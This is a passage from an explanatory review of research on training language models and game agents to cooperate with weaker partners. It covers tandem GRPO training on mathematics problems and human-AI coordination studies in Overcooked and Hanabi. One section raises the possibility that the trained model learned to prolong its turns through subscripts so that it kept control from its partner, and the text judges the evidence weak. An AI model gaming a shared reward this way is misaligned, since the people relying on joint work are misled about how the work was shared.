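where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation. The update makes every token in an attempt more probable if the advantage is positive, and less probable if it is negative. GRPO also limits how far a single update can push these probabilities.

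Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of $0.75/0.43\approx 1.73$ and each wrong one has an advantage of about $-0.58$. On an easier problem with six correct attempts out of eight, each correct attempt has an advantage of about 0.58 and each wrong one about $-1.73$. A correct answer to the harder problem therefore has three times the advantage of a correct answer to the easier one.

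If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) describes small models that already solved every training problem before reinforcement learning began. Every attempt earned a reward of 1, so training left the models unchanged.

### Adding the junior

Jiao and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small, openly available language model with about four billion parameters. They trained one senior with ordinary GRPO and another with tandem rollouts, using the same problems and settings. The problems came from DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 questions from past mathematics competitions. Each update used 16 problems with eight solutions to each, and each solution was limited to 3,000 tokens.

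The junior was a frozen copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Both partners were identical before the first update, so it made no difference which one wrote the next word. Jiao and colleagues chose this setup to study how reinforcement learning affects compatibility when the partners start with the same skill and style.

In the tandem run, GRPO compares eight solutions that the senior and junior have written together. It applies each solution's advantage only to the senior's tokens, so the loss is

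$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t:\,a_t=\text{senior}}A\,\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid h_t)\Big],$$

leaving out the limit on the size of an update. Nothing in the loss trains the senior to reproduce the junior's tokens, so if it ends up writing more like its junior than the GRPO senior does, direct imitation can't be the reason.

A mistake by the junior still counts against the senior's good steps in the same solution. But each solution to a problem has its own coin flips, so the effect of these mistakes should partly average out over many groups.

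### How a senior could keep control

A model that improves faster than its partner can raise the joint reward by doing more of the work. The coin is fair, so the senior can't change how often it wins a draw, but it can influence how much it writes between draws. If the senior writes $L_S$ tokens on average for every draw it wins, and the junior writes $L_J$, the senior's share of the solution is

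$$\frac{L_S}{L_S+L_J}.$$

Jiao and colleagues chose word-length turns because, if turns lasted a sentence or paragraph, a senior could increase $L_S$ by delaying the end of each one, until the rollouts were almost the same as in solo GRPO. Avoiding the start of a new word is much harder for a model that has to write intelligible English.

About 53,000 of the 151,000 tokens in Qwen3's vocabulary begin with a space and so count as the start of a new word. After each such token, a fair draw decides which model writes the next token. One model can therefore start a word that takes several tokens and the other can finish it.

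The extra draw after 32 tokens without a new word kept either model from monopolising the early rollouts. It reduced but didn't remove the incentive to avoid word boundaries. If the junior averaged two tokens per draw and the senior always reached the limit, the senior would still write 32 of every 34 tokens, or 94%.

The first version of the paper contains a faint sign that the tandem senior may have learned to prolong its turns. It used some subscripts more often than either the junior or the GRPO senior did. A subscript 1, for example, appeared 55 times in its solutions, 4 times in the GRPO senior's and never in the junior's. Subscripts follow a letter without a space, so they lengthen the stretches of text in which control can't switch between models. The counts are too small to show that the senior learned to do this, and Jiao and colleagues interpret the subscripts simply as compact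 notation. Their software records which model wrote each token, so they could check whether the senior's share grew during training.

### Results alone and with the junior

Jiao and colleagues report their results as pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts at a problem is correct. To estimate it, they generate a larger number of attempts, $n$, count the correct ones, $c$, and work out how often a random choice of $k$ attempts would include a correct one:

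$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If two of eight attempts are correct, pass@1 is 25%, but pass@4 is $1-15/70$, or about 79%. A model can therefore have a high pass@4 without being reliable on a single attempt.

The test problems came from AMC and AIME, two American school competitions, and from the collections Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. The first version of the paper left out OlympiadBench, which Jiao and colleagues added in a revision later in 2026. In the main test of teamwork, control changed at every blank line, so that each partner wrote one complete step of reasoning before the other took over. These turns are much longer than the ones in training, and they suit a test because the senior isn't learning and can't adapt to the schedule. Averaged over the four sets of problems, the results in the revised version were:

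| | Ordinary GRPO | Tandem training |
|---|---|---|
| Senior alone, pass@4 | 55.6% | 54.9% |
| Senior and junior together, pass@4 (handoff accuracy) | 52.4% | 54.7% |
| Share of solo score retained (handoff robustness) | 94.3% | 99.8% |

The last row is calculated from unrounded scores. Both seniors did better alone than the model they started from, and the small difference between their solo scores is well within the margin of error. With the junior, the tandem senior scored 2.3 points more than the GRPO senior. Its slightly lower solo score also raises its robustness, because robustness is the team score divided by the solo score, but this explains little of the difference between the two seniors. If the tandem senior had scored 55.6% alone, as the GRPO senior did, its team score of 54.7% would still have given a robustness of about 98%.

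The GRPO senior working alone scored about a point more than the tandem team. Tandem training helps when a handoff is unavoidable, or when the partner's involvement is valuable for some other reason.

Handoffs only slightly reduce even the GRPO senior's performance. Zhang and colleagues offer a possible explanation from experiments with Qwen3-4B-Base, a related but less extensively trained model. They compared it with a version trained with GRPO and found that the two models' most likely next token was usually the same. When the original model wrote the solution but used the trained model's choice wherever the two differed, about 4% of the time, it recovered 90.5% of GRPO's improvement on AIME problems. Starting the original model's answer with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening word, recovered 35% alone.

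A senior trained with GRPO may therefore need to make only a few decisions to guide its junior toward a better solution. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, however, the trained model made every decision on which the two models disagreed. When control switches between the models in turns, the junior makes all the decisions within its own steps, including some important ones.

Combining two models can also raise pass@k by making the attempts more varied. With 256 attempts at each problem, Zhang and colleagues' combination solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model alone solved 61.4%, although the combination was slightly less accurate on a single attempt. Some of the teams' success at pass@4 may come from such variety. This would help both seniors' teams, so it does not readily explain the difference between them, but it is a reason not to conclude from the 99.8% figure that handoffs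 barely reduce accuracy on a single attempt.

### How certain the difference is

The error bars on the two teams' scores overlap. In the first version, at pass@8, the GRPO team scored 52.7% and the tandem team 55.8%, with standard errors of 2.3 and 2.4 points. If the scores were independent, the standard error of their 3.1-point difference would be about 3.3 points, so the difference could easily be chance.

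But the scores are not independent, because both teams attempted the same problems. Much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of test problems, which affects both teams similarly. Jiao and colleagues therefore compared the teams problem by problem on AMC, AIME and Minerva. The average difference was 1.42 points at pass@1 and 2.07 points at pass@8, where the standard error was about 1.1 points. In the first version's figures, the difference was significant at pass@1, 2, 4 and 8, with p-values from 0.004 to 0.034.

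These tests were one-sided, so they checked only for a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would double the p-values, and the result at pass@8 would no longer be significant at the usual 5% level. The four tests also use the same solutions, so they are not independent. More importantly, they account for chance variation in the choice of problems but not in the training. Another pair of seniors, trained with different random draws, might differ by more or less than these two. Eight repeated training runs helped to settle that question for the chess engine ATT.

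The advantage also varied by test. It was largest on AIME, where it reached 6.6 points at pass@8 in the revised version, but that test has only 90 problems. In the first version's results at pass@4, it was 2.5 points on the 121 AMC problems and 0.2 on the 272 Minerva problems. Tandem training may help more on hard problems, where solutions have more opportunities for error, but results on a few AIME problems could also explain the pattern.

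The result does not depend on strict alternation. Jiao and colleagues repeated the test with a fair draw at each blank line to decide which model writes next. In the first version, the tandem team again scored 55.8% at pass@8, while the GRPO team rose to 54.0%, narrowing the gap from 3.1 points to 1.8. Random draws make the test easier to pass because the senior will usually write more than half of the steps in some of the eight attempts, which never happens under strict alternation.

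### How predictable the senior is to its junior

Jiao and colleagues also measured whether the junior could predict the senior's solutions, a property they call junior legibility. They gave the junior a solution that the senior had written alone and recorded, at each point, the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. The average surprise, or cross-entropy, is

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_{\text{junior}}(y_t\mid h_t),$$

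where $T$ is the number of tokens. A lower figure means that the junior found the text more predictable.

The junior's average surprise was 0.118 for the tandem senior's tokens and 0.129 for the GRPO senior's, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 88.9% and 87.9%. The improvement was clearest on Minerva, where surprise was 0.093 for the tandem senior and 0.113 for the GRPO senior. There was no improvement on AIME, where both scored 0.147. Tandem training improved teamwork most on AIME, so the two benefits do not seem to be correlated across benchmarks.

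A second measure compares the models' complete predictions for the next token. It adds up the probability they share:

$$\alpha=\sum_v\min\big(\pi_\theta(v\mid h),\,\pi_{\text{junior}}(v\mid h)\big).$$

The overlap would be 100% for identical models. It averaged 97.2% for the tandem senior and 95.7% for the GRPO senior, so tandem training removed about a third of the remaining disagreement. Unlike the surprise, the overlap improved on all four sets of problems.

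A senior's solutions would also be more predictable to the junior if they had simply become more repetitive. Jiao and colleagues tested for this by measuring how predictable each senior's solutions were to the senior itself, and found that repetition did not explain the difference.

The first version gives examples of habits that GRPO introduced and tandem training largely avoided. The GRPO senior often labelled the cases in its working with suffixes such as "-F" and "-G". It used each of the most common suffixes between 71 and 146 times, compared with at most 11 times for the junior and 30 for the tandem senior. It also wrote "Answer" 419 times, compared with 51 for the junior and 116 for the tandem senior. Jiao and colleagues attribute the change to the junior's inability to continue from such choices, but it's hard to see why a label or the word "Answer" would stop the junior from continuing.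 The joint reward may just have given the senior less reason to develop those habits.

Of the 500 tokens whose use GRPO had increased most, the tandem senior used 87% of them less than the GRPO model did. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the tokens were selected for being extreme in the GRPO model, and almost any other model will use them less. In the overall comparison, which avoids this problem, the tandem senior's choice of words was about 14% closer to the junior's.

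All these measures are about prediction, and a junior may find a false statement highly predictable or be surprised by a clear and useful idea. Readable text also doesn't necessarily reveal how the model arrived at its answer, as *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) argues about reasoning models in general. The tandem senior drifted less from its starting point, which could make its reasoning easier for people to follow, but no one has tested whether it does.

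### Less training and explicit penalties

The tandem senior may have drifted less because it trained for less time. Jiao and colleagues selected the checkpoint where each senior performed best, testing the tandem senior with its junior and the GRPO senior alone. These checkpoints came after 120 updates for the tandem senior and 200 for the GRPO senior.

The GRPO senior after 120 updates was slightly more legible to the junior than the tandem senior was, but less capable. Early stopping alone can therefore produce the gain in legibility, so the case for tandem training is that it combines legibility with solo skill and successful handoffs.

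An explicit penalty is another way to keep a model close to its starting point. At each token, one can measure how far the senior's predictions differ from the junior's with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\text{KL}=\sum_v\pi_\theta(v\mid h)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{junior}}(v\mid h)},$$

and add this to the GRPO loss, multiplied by a chosen strength $\beta$. The divergence is zero when the predictions agree, and large when the senior favours tokens that the junior considers unlikely. The senior still writes its solutions alone, which makes the method simpler than tandem training.

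The penalty and the joint reward can favour opposite choices. Suppose the junior would try a clever substitution only once in a hundred attempts, but finishes the problem 90% of the time once the substitution is in place. The junior would often choose a more familiar opening, but it then makes a sign error and succeeds only 30% of the time. The penalty favours the familiar opening, whereas the joint reward favours the substitution because the pair succeeds more often after it.

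A weak penalty did not remove the handoff loss. In the first version's pass@8 figures, the penalised senior scored 56.0% alone, the same as ordinary GRPO. With the junior it scored 52.9%, almost the same as GRPO's 52.7%. The tandem senior scored 55.2% alone and 55.8% with the junior. A strong penalty made the senior more legible but lowered its solo score by more than five points, and its team also did worse.

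In their revised version, Jiao and colleagues claim only that none of the penalty strengths $\beta$ they tried preserved both skill and teamwork. They had first argued that no choice of $\beta$ could close the gap, since neither the solo reward nor the penalty depends on whether the junior can finish the problem. That premise is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. An extremely strong penalty would keep the senior identical to the junior, so handoffs wouldn't hurt performance, although the senior would also have learned nothing. Only experiments can show whether some intermediate strength preserves both skill and teamwork.

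### The cost of training in pairs

Tandem training runs two models for every token, because both must process the shared text, although only one writes at a time. The first prototype ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte graphics processor after 512 tokens, and on shorter solutions it was about four times slower than efficient software running one model. Jiao and colleagues then modified that software to run both models together, each on its own processor, which reduced the slowdown to about a factor of two.

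The tandem senior took 9.4 hours to reach its best point, about 20% longer than the GRPO senior's 7.8 hours. Each tandem update took about 4.7 minutes, twice as long as GRPO's 2.3, but the tandem senior needed fewer updates. If it had needed 200, training would have taken nearly 16 hours. Using the trained senior alone takes no more compute than using any other model of its size.

Longer training might not have helped, because the first version of the paper reports that the tandem senior's performance fell sharply if training continued for long enough. Jiao and colleagues suggest that the joint solutions fail more often as the senior becomes less like its frozen partner, but they leave the cause for future work. Anyone using the method would have to watch for the decline and keep an earlier version of the senior.

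### Other partners

A junior that shares the senior's origins is convenient for an experiment but unlike most partners the senior would meet in use. In the first version, Jiao and colleagues also paired the seniors with two smaller Qwen3 models that had played no part in training. The averages over AMC, AIME and Minerva were:

| Junior | Handoff accuracy at pass@4, GRPO / tandem | Junior's average surprise, GRPO / tandem |
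|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.9% / 48.4% | 0.493 / 0.497 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.8% / 50.1% | 0.435 / 0.433 |
| Qwen3-4B (training partner) | 49.3% / 52.1% | 0.132 / 0.122 |

The tandem senior did better on average than the GRPO senior with both new juniors, though not on every set of problems. Its solutions were no more predictable to these juniors than the GRPO senior's, so predictability can't explain the better teamwork in these pairs. The gain in legibility seems to be specific to the junior it trained with. Jiao and colleagues warn against treating these results as evidence that the teamwork generalises widely.

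The GRPO senior scored almost as high with the 1.7-billion-parameter junior as with the 4-billion one. The seniors may therefore be doing much of the difficult work themselves or correcting the juniors' mistakes.

No direct replication seems to have appeared by early October 2026. The closest related experiment is in *Allspark* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which also trained a model to share its reasoning with a frozen copy of itself and left the copy's tokens out of the loss. The partners took turns writing sections of the reasoning, and the frozen copy always gave the final answer. The aim, the reverse of tandem training's, was to prepare the trained model to work with a stronger partner.

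Their small model, Qwen3-1.7B, then joined a frozen Qwen3-4B on 128 mathematics questions and 128 logic questions:

| Who contributes to the reasoning | Mathematics | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B alone | 96.9% | 81.2% |
| With the small model before training | 93.0% | 79.7% |
| With the small model after ordinary reinforcement learning | 89.8% | 79.6% |
| With the small model after shared training | 96.1% | 82.8% |

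Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the small model's mathematics score from 81.3% to 89.8% but made it a worse partner for the larger model. Jiao and colleagues' results contain no example this clear of better solo performance leading to worse teamwork. Shared training did not have this effect, although in mathematics the larger model still did slightly better alone. The evidence is preliminary because Liang and colleagues trained each version only once, took one answer to each question, and tested on the same questions they had used to choose which stage of training to keep. The 6.3-point difference in mathematics amounts to eight questions.

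The reported gains are larger with much bigger models on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Adding the trained partner raised the score of Kimi K2.6 by 11.5 points and that of Nemotron 3 Ultra by 5.2 or 17.7, depending on the setting. But some of the gain may come from the paired procedure, which ended the reasoning and requested an answer when the limit was reached, whereas a model working alone had to move on to its answer unprompted. The comparison also doesn't include a partner that trained alone, so it doesn't show how much the shared training contributed.

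A related result suggests that training with a varied pool of juniors could help. *Training Language Models to Cooperate with Inference-Time Controllers* (2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems under controllers, programs that organise the reasoning into a particular workflow. Models trained with one controller became too specialised and did worse under new combinations, while models trained with several adapted better. Unlike a junior, a controller does not write half the solution, so the comparison is only suggestive.

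Even a varied pool would lack partners that make mistakes as people do until language models have a counterpart to Maia.

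## People paired with agents trained on imitated human play

Researchers have trained models to imitate recorded human play in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, trained agents alongside these models, and then tested the agents with real people. Carroll and colleagues did this first, in 2019, and found that the training helped agents play better with people, though by less than tests with an artificial partner had suggested. Agents in later studies did better still, mostly because they trained with a range of partners instead of a single imitation.

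### Two cooks in one kitchen

Each player controls a cook on a small grid. At every timestep both players act at once, and each can move in one of four directions, wait, or interact with whatever the cook is facing. To make and serve a soup, they put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 timesteps, transfer the soup to a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns the team 20 points, and a game in the main experiments lasts 400 timesteps.

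The original version has five kitchen layouts. In one, Coordination Ring, the players carry things between opposite corners of a loop-shaped corridor. They can go clockwise or anticlockwise, but if they choose different directions, they meet head-on and one has to give way. Carroll and colleagues observed that agents trained by self-play usually expected traffic in only one direction on each part of the task. People had no such preference, so the agents often collided with them and kept pushing until the person gave way.

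### Training beside a clone

The imitations came from behaviour cloning, which trains a policy $\pi$ on recorded examples of a situation $s$ and the action $a$ that a person took in it. Training maximises

$$\sum_{(s,a)}\log\pi(a\mid s),$$

so that the actions people actually took become more probable. Maia learned in a similar way from millions of games, but Carroll and colleagues had only between 12 and 17 usable games for each layout.

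The researchers divided these games at random into two groups and trained a clone on each. One clone was the agent's training partner, and the other served as the human proxy in tests. Both clones sometimes repeated the same useless action, such as walking into the other player, so the researchers added a rule that made a stuck clone act at random. On three layouts, most of the clones, when paired with copies of themselves, scored about as well as an average person. They did much worse on the other two: Forced Coordination, where neither player can serve a soup alone, and Counter Circuit, where passing onions across a counter works better than carrying them around it.

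The agent then trained by reinforcement learning beside the frozen clone. On most layouts, agents that trained with a competent clone from the start never learned to play well, because they let the clone earn the points. The researchers therefore started with self-play on every layout except Forced Coordination and gradually replaced the copy of the agent with the clone. Tandem training avoids this problem in practice because its seniors are already capable when training begins.

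As in tandem training, the partner is fixed, weaker than a fully trained agent, and shares a single reward with it. Unlike the juniors in the language-model papers, the partner imitates people. The main difference from tandem training is that the agent never hands control of its cook to the clone, so it can finish what it starts. The closest thing to a handoff is a half-filled pot, because either player can add the last onion, but neither needs to follow the other's reasoning to do so. On most layouts one cook can make soup alone, so a capable agent can raise the joint score without cooperating much.

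### Results with the proxy and with people

For comparison, Carroll and colleagues trained some agents by self-play and others in a population of three that played with one another. Both kinds scored very well with the partners they had trained with. With the human proxy, they scored much lower and struggled to match what the first clone scored with the same partner. The agent trained beside that clone did much better. It still scored less than an agent trained beside the proxy itself, which shows that practising with an imperfect copy of the eventual partner lowers the score. The paper plots these average scores but doesn't list them.

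An inaccurate model could hurt an agent even more if the agent planned its moves by predicting its partner's. On the two layouts where such planning was feasible, a planner with an exact model of the proxy worked well with it. When the planner used the clone as its model instead, the pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing. The experiment somewhat exaggerates the danger, because both players always chose their most likely action, so no random move could break the loop.

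In the user study, 60 people recruited online each played all five layouts with one type of agent. The clone-trained agent outscored the self-play and population-trained agents on three layouts and roughly matched the better of them on the other two. Its overall advantage over both was statistically significant ($p=0.01$ and $p<0.01$, respectively). In some cases, a person paired with it outscored two people playing together. Carroll and colleagues describe the results as the same pattern as with the proxy, "though less strongly".

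Many participants seemed more interested in testing the agent than in making soup, and some deliberately got in its way. The researchers excluded these games from the main analysis. When they were included, the advantage over self-play was no longer significant ($p=0.06$), but the advantage over population training remained.

The results with the proxy and with people also come from different agents, because the researchers improved the training settings after the user study and updated only the simulated results. Better training may therefore explain some of the difference between the two sets of results.

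### Why the advantage shrank

Carroll and colleagues suspect the main reason is that people adapt. In a layout called Cramped Room, a self-play agent carrying soup always turned right and then down, even when a person was standing in the way and another route was open. People, unlike the proxy, could learn to keep clear of that corner. Such learning helps self-play agents more than the clone-trained agent, because self-play agents have more rigid habits to work around. The clone-trained agent also never learned to take advantage of an adaptable partner, because the clone it trained with didn't adapt.

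People may adapt a great deal without changing the team's score. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) describes software for running such studies online and reports an Overcooked experiment in which people made a growing share of the deliveries while the team's performance stayed about the same.

The quality of the clone probably matters too. The clone-trained agent did worse with people on Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the clones were poor models of human play. In games with people, both clones still predicted the person's actions much better than the self-play and population-trained agents did.

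A clone behaves more erratically than a trained agent and so leads its partner into a wider variety of situations, which might also explain the original advantage. If so, practice with any erratic partner might have helped, even one that didn't resemble a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because population training should also make agents more robust and had not solved the problem. But their population had only three members, and they suggested training one agent on many different kitchens as a further test.

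Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained agents without human play, using a large variety of computer-generated kitchens and a pool of artificial partners. In a study with 73 people on the Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit layouts, their agent scored higher than five others, although it had never trained on either layout and four of the others had. Varied training can therefore provide much of the benefit that human recordings were meant to provide. The study did not include a clone-trained agent, so we can't tell from it whether imitation would have added anything.

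### Modelling many partners at once

A single clone is a poor substitute for a group of people with different habits. If half the recorded players always go clockwise and half anticlockwise, a clone that considers only the current situation may choose a direction at random each time, which none of the recorded players did. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* with GAMMA, which learns a model that can produce many partners, each with a consistent style.

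The model has two parts. An encoder $q$ compresses the record of a game, $\tau$, into a short list of numbers, $z$, which represents the player's style. A decoder $p$ predicts the player's next action from $z$ and everything that has happened so far. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid\tau)}\Big[\sum_t\log p(a_t\mid z,\tau_{<t})\Big]-\beta\,\text{KL}\big(q(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big).$$

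The first term is behaviour cloning with the style as an extra input. The second, whose strength is $\beta$, keeps the styles close to a standard bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. A random draw from that distribution should then give a plausible partner, possibly with a mixture of styles that no recorded player had. The agent meets a new partner in each training game and learns to maximise

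$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}\big[V(\pi,\mu_z)\big],$$

where $V$ is the expected joint reward of the agent's policy $\pi$ and a partner $\mu_z$ with style $z$.

A few dozen recordings of people are too few to train such a model well, so Liang and colleagues first trained it on 100,000 simulated games between artificial agents and then adjusted it with the human recordings. They also ran those recordings through the encoder and averaged the resulting styles to get $\bar z$. They drew training partners from around $\bar z$ instead of zero, so the agent practised most with partners whose styles were close to the human average.

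### How GAMMA compared with one clone

The user study had 80 participants, who played 60-second games with nine types of agent in random order. It used Counter Circuit and a new layout, Multi-strategy Counter, where players can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. The average scores of five of the agents were:

| Training partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
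|---|---|---|
| One clone of human play | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| GAMMA, human play only | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| Population of artificial agents | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| GAMMA, same population | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| GAMMA, same population and human play | 91.1 | 93.1 |

The standard errors range from about 1.4 to 3.2 points. On Counter Circuit, the full version of GAMMA scored 70% more than the agent trained beside one clone. On Multi-strategy Counter it scored only 9% more, a difference that could easily be chance ($p=0.43$). The margins over the most competitive earlier methods are 60% and 43% in the paper's text, but 20% and 9% when calculated from its scores.

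An earlier set of results, in an appendix, shows a similar pattern. The version of GAMMA that used both kinds of data scored 82.8 on Counter Circuit, compared with 61.8 for the clone-trained agent, and 103.8 on Multi-strategy Counter, compared with 97.7. For that version, Liang and colleagues used the human recordings to adjust only the decoder. When they adjusted the encoder as well, the score rose to 91.8 on Counter Circuit but fell to 34.1 on Multi-strategy Counter. They attribute the drop to overfitting, in which the model learns the peculiarities of the few recordings instead of general features of human play. Stronger limits on how far the model could move from its starting point largely removed the problem in simulated tests.

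The last two rows of the table give the best estimate of what human data adds, because both agents used the same method and the same artificial population. The gain was 10 points on Counter Circuit and about 5 on Multi-strategy Counter, where it was not much larger than the margin of error. Switching from a fixed population to generated partners, with no human data, added 5 points on Counter Circuit and 24 on Multi-strategy Counter.

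Participants' ratings didn't always match the scores. On Multi-strategy Counter, people rated the agent trained with GAMMA on human play alone more favourably than the clone-trained agent, although the GAMMA agent scored lower. One participant complained that the clone-trained agent "did everything by himself" and ignored onions left on the counter for it. A team can therefore score well even when one partner does most of the work.

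### What a proxy test can miss

Liang and colleagues used a human proxy to compare agents trained with artificial partners, but they did not trust it to judge agents trained on human recordings. An agent that has practised with one clone can exploit weaknesses that the proxy, another clone, probably shares. In proxy tests on Counter Circuit, the full version of GAMMA learned faster than the clone-trained agent but ended up no better. These tests missed the study's largest advantage over clone training, the 70% difference measured with people on the same layout.

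The 2019 results fit this account, because the clone-trained agent also looked better with a proxy than with people. In both studies the proxy was a clone made by the same method as the training partner, so the test favoured the agent trained on clones. Testing a tandem-trained senior with the junior from its training could overstate the senior's ability for a similar reason, and to a greater degree, because it practised with that same partner.

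Proxy tests sometimes correctly predict which agent will do best with people. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the same agent came first with clones and with people, and none of the agents had trained on clones. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) reports that researchers rarely test how well rankings with artificial partners predict results with people. It describes a planned study in which 100 participants will play a different game alone and with each of four types of agent, partly to find out whether the rankings hold.

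### Better imitations and harder partners

One response to a weak clone is to build a stronger imitation, as Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) did for the card game Hanabi in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*. They point out that a clone often plays worse than the average person it learned from. It also doesn't respond sensibly to conventions that people never used, so an agent may learn strange moves that happen to work with the clone but confuse a person.

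Their improved human model looks ahead to estimate the value $Q(a)$ of each action $a$, and combines it with the clone's predictions:

$$P(a)\propto\pi_{\text{clone}}(a)\,\exp\!\big(Q(a)/\lambda\big).$$

With a large $\lambda$, the model plays much like the clone. A smaller $\lambda$ gives more weight to strong play, but the model still avoids actions that people would hardly ever choose. The researchers varied $\lambda$ to get human-like partners of different strengths. Out of a maximum of 25 points, the original clone averaged 19.7 when playing with itself, and the improved model averaged between 21.8 and 22.7.

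They then trained an agent beside this model, with an extra incentive to choose human-like moves, and let it search ahead during play. In experiments with expert players, it did better than an agent trained beside an ordinary clone. It also outperformed human experts as a partner for players of mixed ability who had no chance to agree on conventions beforehand. These gains can't be attributed to the stronger imitation alone, since the agent's training and how it played also changed.

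Other researchers have tried to make practice harder instead of more human. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, used a GAMMA model trained on artificial agents and added a second program that searches for styles the agent handles badly. For a partner $P$ and the agent $C$, this program maximises

$$V(P,P)-V(P,C),$$

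the amount by which $P$ does better with its own copy than with the agent. A partner that stands in a corner is useless to the program, because it scores nothing with its copy either. The program therefore has a reason to find partners who can cooperate, but not yet with this agent.

In a study with 40 people, this agent, trained without any human recordings, beat a clone-trained one on both Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter. On Counter Circuit it did about as well as the version of GAMMA trained on artificial agents, and on Multi-strategy Counter it did 38% better. The reported p-values, one as low as $10^{-181}$, are far too small for a test that counts each of 40 people once. The analysis probably treated repeated measurements from the same players as independent, so the results are less certain than they appear.

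*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes an agent that was also trained without human data. The agent sorts partners into types and keeps revising its guess of a partner's type during a game, so it can respond when a person changes strategy. The paper reports that this agent did better than existing methods with human partners in a more demanding version of Overcooked.

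### How much the imitation has to resemble people

Agents trained with a clone, a model that imitates human play, do better with people than agents trained by self-play. Compared with stronger alternatives, the benefit of training with a single clone is inconsistent. In the study by Liang and colleagues, the clone-trained agent scored 30% lower on Counter Circuit and 33% higher on Multi-strategy Counter than the agent trained with the best artificial population. The lower score is consistent with the poor quality of the Counter Circuit clones in 2019. Clone quality has no comparable measure on Multi-strategy Counter, the newer layout, so it isn't clear whether a better imitation explains the higher score.

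None of these experiments varied only the quality of the imitation. This would be straightforward to do in chess. Researchers could train versions of Maia on progressively fewer games, train a senior beside each version, and pair all the seniors with people. If the seniors' results with people improved steadily with Maia's accuracy, that would be good evidence that realistic partners are worth the effort. If the results hardly changed, a less human-like junior that is easier to build might be enough.

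## People paired with agents trained with partners of varied skill

Researchers can train an agent with a large pool of artificial partners, including some that play badly, instead of having it imitate recorded human play. When one group removed the bad players from such a pool, the resulting agent did much worse with people. This experiment is the closest anyone has come to testing with people the idea behind tandem training, that practice with weaker partners makes an agent a better partner. However, it used Overcooked, where players don't hand work over the way they do in tandem training.

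### Half-trained agents as partners

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method called Fictitious Co-Play. The researchers first trained 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random starting point so that they could settle on different conventions. They kept three versions, or checkpoints, of each agent: the untrained network, the version that scored closest to half the agent's final score, and the finished player. They then froze these 96 partners and trained a new agent with a randomly chosen one in each game.

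With $\mu_i^k$ for version $k$ of partner $i$, and $V$ for the expected joint reward as before, the new agent learns to maximise

$$\frac{1}{96}\sum_{i=1}^{32}\;\sum_{k\,\in\,\{\text{untrained, half-trained, finished}\}}V(\pi,\mu_i^k).$$

The agent therefore spends two-thirds of its practice with partners that never finished learning. These partners require no extra training, because training the strong ones produces them anyway. They are earlier checkpoints from other training runs and may have habits unfamiliar to the agent, whereas the junior in the competition mathematics experiments was an earlier checkpoint of the senior itself. The agent's network has a memory, so it can respond to what its current partner has done earlier in the game.

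In the human study, 114 people recruited online each played 20 one-minute games in five kitchens modelled on those of the 2019 Overcooked study. After every two games, they said which partner they preferred. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more dishes on average than teams with a self-play agent, an agent from a population of 32 that trained with one another, or an agent trained beside a clone of human play ($p<0.001$ for each). People also preferred it to all three, though only narrowly to the clone-trained agent ($p=0.047$).

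People spent much of the game standing still, which self-play agents rarely encounter in training. One participant complained that some partners "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way". The Fictitious Co-Play agent moved more than the other agents in four of the five kitchens, probably because it found ways around people. In kitchens with two cooking pots, it used both about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

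### Taking the weaker partners away

To find out how much the weaker partners mattered, Strouse and colleagues trained another agent with only the 32 finished players. They also tried giving the finished players different network designs, some with no memory and some much smaller, as an alternative source of variety. The table shows the average number of dishes each agent delivered with three kinds of artificial partner that it had not met in training:

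| Partner in the test | All three versions | Finished players only | Finished players only, with varied designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Self-play agents at all stages of training | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Removing the weaker versions also cut the pool from 96 partners to 32, but the smaller pool doesn't explain the drop. When the pool had only 12 partners, all three versions of four agents, the new agent still delivered 8.4 dishes with the clone. Varying the partners' designs helped only when the weaker versions were missing, and then recovered just part of the loss.

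The result held with people. They delivered fewer dishes with the agent that had trained only with finished players ($p<0.001$) and liked it less ($p=0.003$). Strouse and colleagues plot the scores without listing them, but their test statistics allow a rough estimate of the difference. Each of the five agents in the study took part in about 456 of the 2,280 games, so a test statistic of $t$ corresponds to a difference of about

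$$t\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{456}}$$

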